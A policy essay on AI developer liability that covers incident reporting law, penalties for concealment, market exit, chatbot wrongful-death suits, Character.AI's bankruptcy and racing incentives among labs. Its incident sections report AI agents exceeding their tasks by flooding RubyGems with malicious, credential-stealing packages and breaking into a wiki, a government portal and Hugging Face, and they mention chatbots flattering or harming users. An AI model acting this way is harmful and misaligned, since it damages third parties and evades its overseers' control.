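The University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about errors and offer compensation when the care had been poor. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell by about 36% and lawsuits by about 65%, relative to the number of patients. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. None of the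 four had worse trends in claims or costs.

Many states have instead passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits, and that doctors who do not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued. Hospitals seem to have avoided extra lawsuits by offering explanations and money, and an AI lab could do the same without any change in the law.

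#### AI incidents that outsiders found

Over two days in May 2026, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies could not work out the attack's purpose.

The public learned who was responsible in September, when outside researchers Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They traced the packages to OpenAI, partly because hundreds had "oai" in their names. They concluded that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials, but did not know whether the attempt had succeeded.

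OpenAI then confirmed that its systems had used the site but described their tasks as harmless, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI also said it could not confirm that the systems had tried to exploit security flaws. It is unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, so it may have been unaware rather than hiding anything.

In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about this for weeks before the company confirmed it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general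 public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until its internal investigation was complete.

#### What the law requires labs to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
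- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A developer could reasonably argue that RubyGems' four-day freeze on new users was none of these. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report about the freeze. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the wiki either.

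OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it did but warn that future incidents may not qualify, while Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. The EU's AI Office found OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation, so a lab that reports can attract more scrutiny than one that stays silent. The code of practice that OpenAI signed includes a reassurance to developers that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

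California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

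#### Making silence the expensive choice

Suppose a lab discovers that it has caused harm nobody else knows about. If it reports the harm, it pays *L*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, and then it pays *L* plus a penalty *F* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper if *L* is less than *q* · (*L* + *F*), which means that

*F* > *L* · (1 − *q*) / *q*

| Chance that someone finds out | Penalty needed if the harm costs the lab $10 million |
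|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 20% | $40 million |
| 5% | $190 million |

If a hidden error has a 20% chance of being discovered, a lab should pay $10 million for an error it reports and more than $50 million for one it is caught hiding. Without the higher penalty, a lab that hides its errors would expect to pay only $2 million for each one instead of $10 million, so it would have less reason to report errors or to prevent them.

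California's maximum fine of $1 million would be enough to deter a developer from concealing an incident only if the chance of discovery were above 91%. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. A fine that large would be enough even if the chance of discovery were 2%, but only for an incident the developer clearly had to report.

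A penalty for hiding errors also gives a lab a reason not to look for them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, therefore proposes specifying what data labs must keep. It also proposes extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training and internal use, requiring independent investigations of the serious ones, and testing safe harbours for early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, suggests a kind of bond that developers would get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

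The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers voluntary sharing of near misses and warns that broad reporting duties could discourage it. Aviation's reporting system is also voluntary, but it is used by thousands of pilots who each have a licence to protect, whereas a frontier lab can route every report through its lawyers. It seems better to require companies to report and let their employees report voluntarily to a neutral body, with protection from the regulator's penalties but not from victims' claims.

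### Leaving the market

In the 1980s, many parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that lawsuits rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and that two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Federal health officials recommended delaying some booster doses because there was not enough vaccine. Later research mostly found that DTP had not caused the permanent brain damage behind many of the lawsuits.

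Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People with a vaccine injury must first claim from a federal fund, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time of vaccination, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. A claimant who rejects the award can still sue, but *Bruesewitz* ruled out claims that the vaccine had a defective design. The fund has paid more than $5 billion.

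A tax on each dose pays for the fund. At first the tax varied by vaccine, from $4.56 for a dose of DTP to 6 cents for a vaccine against only diphtheria and tetanus. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The tax makes a manufacturer's costs predictable, but a manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer still pays the same rate.

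The vaccine scheme depends on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve every vaccine before sale. AI has no comparable regulator, so a compensation fund paid for by a flat tax would remove labs' financial reason to be careful without putting anything in its place. A tax that fell when an auditor confirmed better safeguards would keep some of that incentive, as private insurance did for fuel tank owners in Michigan.

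#### When suppliers leave

Lawsuits can also make suppliers withdraw. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed, and the company went bankrupt. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost every case but spent heavily on lawyers. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

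*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for new implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices after suppliers of implant materials faced a greater risk of being sued. Patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not clearly fall. In 1998 Congress protected these suppliers from most such lawsuits.

Patent counts measure inventions rather than patients' health. Liability can also encourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting doctors' and hospitals' liability were associated with fewer medical device patents, perhaps because the laws reduced demand for devices that prevent mistakes.

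A frontier lab could be in DuPont's position if a small start-up used its model in a medical product and could not pay the patients it harmed. If hospitals brought in little of the lab's revenue, the lab might ban medical use. But a lab has far more influence over what its model does than DuPont had over the design of a jaw implant. Companies that supply computing power or run tests are more like DuPont, which is a good reason to exempt them from liability unless their own mistake caused the harm.

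#### Which withdrawals are a loss

Strict liability is meant to stop some releases. In Texas, the small drillers that left had the worst environmental records, and better-run companies took over most of their production. Withdrawing a product is a loss only if its total benefits, including those to people who never pay for it, exceed its expected harm. Vaccines easily meet this test because they also protect unvaccinated people.

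A medical model might meet it too, yet cost the lab $10 million more in expected liability than the model could earn. The government could keep the model available by paying the lab more than $10 million to supply it to public hospitals. The lab would still be liable, so it would still gain from making the model safer. Exempting the lab from liability would also keep the model on the market, but would remove that incentive.

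### Moving the liability elsewhere

Polluting subsidiaries emitted more after the Supreme Court protected their parent companies, and small firms entered hazardous industries after liability rules changed. It is less clear how often large companies split themselves up to avoid lawsuits. Lynn LoPucki (1996) argued in *The Death of Liability* that companies could escape almost any judgment by keeping their assets in one legal entity and their risks in another. James White (1998) looked for evidence of this in public companies' accounts and found little. Splitting up a company costs money, and lenders and customers may not trust an entity with no assets.

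A frontier lab might be able to avoid paying damages more easily than a factory owner, because it could run a risky model through a subsidiary that rents its computers and owns almost nothing. A law could prevent this by making whoever controls the model liable, regardless of which company runs it.

#### Contracts with customers

OpenAI's 2024 terms of use capped what a consumer could recover at $100 or the amount she had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A contract can also require a business customer to indemnify the developer against claims by third parties. This may be sensible if the customer controls the risk, for example by deciding whether an AI agent can make payments.

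These contracts do not stop an injured third party from suing the lab. If the customer has agreed to indemnify the lab, the lab can then demand the money back, but it recovers nothing if the customer is bankrupt. An indemnity therefore does most to weaken the lab's reason to be careful when the customer is rich or well insured. The ARCH Act would void indemnities for catastrophes, which few customers could afford to cover. For smaller harms, lawmakers could let companies divide the cost by contract but require the lab to pay the victim first.

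#### Going abroad

Stricter American air pollution rules pushed some production overseas. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that multinationals subject to the rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%, though most of their production stayed in the United States. She studied regulation rather than liability.

An AI lab would gain less from moving than a factory owner would. A factory's pollution mostly stays where the factory is, but a model can cause harm wherever people use it. If the law applies wherever the harm happens, a lab that moves from California to Singapore can still face American lawsuits, and courts can seize its American assets. Under the EU's new product liability directive, victims of a foreign manufacturer's product can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

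The threat of payment does not work against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights for free and has no local assets. There may be no importer, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An American victim could win in court and never collect anything. If liability makes American models more expensive, some customers will switch to the free foreign ones.

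A legislature could make the deployer pay when a victim cannot recover damages from the developer, as the AI LEAD Act would. A business would then save less by choosing a free model with no solvent company behind it. This would not deter criminals, who can download the weights and ignore the law, but they could do that whether or not American labs were liable.

### How to tell if a side effect outweighs the extra care

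Auditors could detect concealment by searching a random sample of each lab's logs for incidents and checking how many the lab had already reported. If a new liability rule reduced reports but not the incidents in the logs, labs would be hiding more incidents rather than taking more care. Even if incidents fell, secrecy could do more harm than the extra care prevented. To measure that harm, investigators would need to count accidents that repeated a failure another lab had kept quiet about, as TWA Flight 514 repeated an earlier crew's mistake. Such repeats are a real danger in AI testing, since one fault in Irregular's tests led to break-ins by four labs' models.

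To judge whether a withdrawal did harm, researchers should look at the safety record of the withdrawn service and at what its users did next. If labs stopped serving hospitals where their models had caused few injuries, and patients then waited longer for a diagnosis or died more often, liability would have removed something valuable. If the withdrawn services had caused most of the incidents, liability would be working as intended.

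Evasion is easier to compare with the gain in care. In the running example, liability persuades a lab to spend $100 million on tests, which cuts expected harm from $200 million to $40 million. If some customers move to an equally useful foreign model that is as dangerous as the untested one, society loses overall once more than 37.5% of the use moves. If the foreign model is twice as dangerous, that threshold falls to one sixth. Governments could estimate the share that moves by surveying businesses, and check court records to see whether a growing share of the damages awarded to victims goes unpaid.

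## Would these costs change decisions at frontier AI labs?

Courts have awarded damages for hospital errors and pollution for decades, but people have been suing AI developers over harm from their models for only about two years. Most of these lawsuits concern chatbots, and they are the closest thing to direct evidence of how AI companies respond to liability.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented characters, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations with the start-up's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Garcia later settled, and her suit set off a wave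 of others, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

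In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

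Some cases concern violence against other people. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

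Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states followed on October 14. The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which brings a deployment error like the Hugging Face break-in before a state court.

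No jury seems to have reached a verdict in any of these cases. At the start of December, the San Francisco families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. These plaintiffs have much better evidence than most victims of an AI break-in would, because they know which model was involved and chat logs record its replies. They still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

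If 50 families each won $20 million, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, which is less than Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. Publicity from the suits, or court orders to change its products, may affect OpenAI more than damages would.

### What the companies changed, and when

| Date | Lawsuits, press and government | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and newspapers cover the case widely | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
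| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Users complain that an update has made ChatGPT flatter them | OpenAI withdraws the update |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI lists planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and California legislators pass a chatbot law | OpenAI launches parental controls |
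| October 2025 | California's governor signs the law, and senators introduce the GUARD Act | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

Most of these changes came within weeks of a lawsuit, but the lawsuits did not necessarily cause them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update four months before the Raines sued. It can hardly have worked out all its safeguards on the day of the suit, so the suit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the content of the safeguards.

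Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors was the most drastic change. It came 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons, not the lawsuits. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits had no influence, because a company still fighting claims has good reason not to suggest that they were justified.

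In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those rules and said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. Unlike Character.AI and OpenAI, it made these changes without facing a lawsuit over a death linked to its chatbots, although it was already fighting other lawsuits over children's safety.

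A smaller case shows how hard it is to credit a lawsuit with changing a lab's decision, even when the dates are exact. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, as soon as it learned of the situation. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs.

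Lawsuits also create some of the publicity that companies respond to. Much of the coverage of the Raine case quoted conversations that the family had included in its complaint, which reporters might never have seen otherwise. Liability therefore helped bring about these changes, but probably more by exposing harm than by making the companies expect to pay for it.

The changes were also a fairly small burden for OpenAI. It did not have to hold back a model to add parental controls, and there is no public sign that a chatbot lawsuit has delayed a major release. It is also unclear how many people the changes protected. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but it was judging its own model's answers and did not measure whether fewer users were harmed.

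### A developer that ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that possible costs from lawsuits had contributed to its failure.

Character.AI would have been in trouble anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on reporting by 404 Media for the finances, puts spending in the first eight months of 2026 at $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so the company was losing at least $4 million a month before legal costs.

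A buyer has agreed to pay more than $32 million for the Character.ai platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court still has to approve both deals. Under-18s' accounts will not pass to the new owner, possibly in part because dozens of state attorneys general had demanded child safety terms in any sale.

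Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. After such a sale, people with claims against the old company normally cannot pursue the buyer and have to share the sale money with other creditors. If Character.AI kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as it did in August, it would lose another $20 million or more before the sales close at the end of December. Families with unsettled claims may have to rely on the company's insurance or on a richer defendant.

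Google had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal that brought Character.AI's founders and dozens of employees back to Google, weeks before Garcia sued. Much of that money reportedly went to Character.AI's shareholders, including the founders. Nothing suggests that they arranged the deal to avoid lawsuits. But it was worth about 50 times what the bankruptcy sales will raise, and the shareholders got the money before any victim could make a claim. A bond posted when the company released its chatbots would have kept some money available, and a clawback could have recovered some of what the founders received.

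### How large a judgment could a frontier lab pay?

Frontier labs are much richer than Character.AI, but their revenue makes them look more able to pay than they are. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 despite $17 billion in revenue (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

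A $20 billion judgment would equal about 15 weeks of Anthropic's revenue, but the company had no operating profit that quarter to pay it from. It would have to use its savings or raise money from investors, who would probably provide it if they thought the business was worth much more than the judgment. Anthropic might well be able to pay $20 billion, then, but it is much harder to see how it could pay $200 billion. BP eventually paid about $65 billion for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, partly by selling oil fields and other property, but a lab that rents much of its computing power has less to sell.

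Anthropic's filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a lab with commitments that large went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim for the contracts it broke. Suppose the suppliers lost about $90 billion, a tenth of the total, the victims had won $20 billion, and the lab's assets sold for $50 billion. If all these creditors ranked equally, each would get about 45% of what they were owed. The victims would get about $9 billion, although the assets could have paid them in full without the suppliers' claims.

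The suppliers' claims affect compensation more than deterrence, because the lab's owners lose their whole stake in a bankruptcy whoever gets the $50 billion. In the running example, a lab saves money by testing if its owners have more than $12.5 billion to lose, and the owners of the leading labs probably do. For a disaster of that size, the main weakness of liability is that victims may never prove their case.

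The lab's limited wealth matters again when the disaster is larger. If a precaution cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, it would prevent $8 billion of expected harm. A lab with $50 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $400 million, so it would pay for the $100 million tests but reject an equally effective precaution that cost $1 billion.

A stricter liability rule cannot close that gap. Compulsory insurance or an industry pool could put more money at stake, though private insurers alone would add little. A penalty for skipping the precaution would only need to slightly exceed $600 million, which a lab with $50 billion could pay.

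### When testing costs a lab its lead

The tests in the running example take time as well as money. Suppose they delay the release by three months and the lab loses a lead over its rivals worth $1 billion. Testing then costs the lab $1.1 billion. Even if the lab has to pay for all of the harm, testing saves it only $160 million, so it skips the tests. Courts would have to make it pay almost seven times the actual harm to change its decision.

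A lab that pays for all the harm gains $60 million from the tests, before subtracting the cost of the delay. If the lead is worth $1 billion over three months, each day of delay costs the lab about $11 million, so it would accept a delay of only five or six days.

But most of that $1 billion may not be a loss to society. If customers buy a similar model from a rival, the rival gains what the first lab loses. Suppose rivals collect $950 million and the delay costs everyone else $50 million, because some people wait longer for a better model. The tests cost society $150 million and prevent $160 million of harm, so they are worth doing. If the delay cost everyone else more than $60 million, it would be better to release the model without these tests or find faster ones.

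Liability may change what labs want from the government more than it changes what they do on their own. Suppose two equally good labs each pay for all the harm they cause. If only one skips the tests, it takes $1 billion of business from the other. The table shows how much better or worse off one lab would be than if both skipped the tests.

| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
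| Lab runs the tests | Gains $60 million | Loses $940 million |
| Lab skips the tests | Gains $1 billion | No change |

Whatever its rival does, the lab does better by skipping the tests. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and each misses a gain of $60 million. Both would benefit from a law that made them test. If they bore only a quarter of the harm, each would instead lose $60 million when both tested, so both would have a reason to lobby against the law. Full liability could therefore help safety rules pass even if it persuaded no lab to slow down on its own.

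Labs take their rivals into account. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver also makes sense if labs would accept a delay that their competitors shared. But these statements are about competition, and labs have published little about how they weigh legal risk in release decisions.

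*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) formally models such a race. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and an accident by the winner is a disaster for all of them. In the model, the danger can rise when there are more teams or when the teams are more hostile to each other. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, which is a reason for transparency laws to reveal labs' precautions rather than how close they are to their next model. The model does not include liability, but it shows that a team may skimp on precautions even when it would suffer from the disaster too.

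A safety rule addresses competition most directly, because it delays every lab it covers. A shared industry pool would help a little by giving rivals a reason to press a careless lab to test. Neither would bind a competitor in China, so the labs they cover could still lose part of their lead to it.

### Labs that think the danger is small

A lab responds to the risk it believes in. Let *b* be the lab's estimate of the risk divided by the true risk. The sum that a lab minimises when it bears a share *s* of the harm then becomes:

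*x* + *s* · *b* · *p*(*x*) · *H*

The lab therefore acts like one that estimates the risk accurately but bears only the share *s* · *b* of the harm. If it bears all the harm but puts the risk at a tenth of its true level, it acts as if it bore a tenth of the harm. Such a lab expects the tests in the running example to save it $16 million, so it will not spend $100 million on them. If it also expects to escape three quarters of the damages, the expected saving falls to $4 million.

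Courts could make up for this by multiplying damages by ten, but labs that estimate the risk accurately would then pay ten times too much. Insurance would work better if the insurer understands the risk, because testing would save the lab $160 million in premiums, whatever the lab thought of the danger. A penalty for skipping required tests works the same way. Both depend on someone outside the lab estimating the risk better than the lab does.

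Competition makes mistaken beliefs more dangerous because the most optimistic lab can release first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call a similar problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because only one member has to misjudge the result. Suppose each of five labs has a 20% chance of underestimating the risk so badly that it skips the tests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab skips them is 67%.

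Lawsuits can correct some of executives' mistaken beliefs about risk. When a court makes a developer hand over its records, or a complaint quotes thousands of messages, executives may learn about dangers that their staff missed or never reported. This works for chatbot harms, which happen to one user at a time, but not for a single enormous disaster.

### Harm that leaves no one to sue

Courts can deal with a stolen database or a wrongful death. If an AI system killed everyone, no plaintiff, court or company would be left, so clawbacks and prison sentences would be impossible. But the executives who approved the release would die too, so they already bear part of the risk.

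An AI executive bears only a tiny share of the extinction risk that her decisions create. Suppose releasing a model adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, the expected harm to other people is more than $100 billion, while the expected harm to the executive is $13. Even if she valued her own life at $10 billion, she would accept the risk to herself for anything over $10,000.

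Most executives also care about their families and other people, and a larger risk would frighten many of them. Few rich people would accept a 1% chance of dying for a bonus. Self-interest therefore gives some protection against risks that executives recognise as large, but very little against small ones, even though a small chance of extinction can mean thousands of expected deaths.

An executive may also believe that a rival will build the same system if her lab does not. Stopping would then hurt her company badly and hardly reduce the danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI from any lab will kill her, and that this would fall to 9.9% if her lab withdrew. If every lab stopped, it might fall almost to zero. She could therefore reasonably refuse to stop alone and still support a rule that stopped everyone.

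For these disasters, the developer has to face the cost before the harm happens. Punitive damages for near misses and a fee on dangerous training runs would both do that, if someone could estimate the risk. A regulator that can block a release also has to judge the danger, but it does not need to put a dollar value on human extinction.
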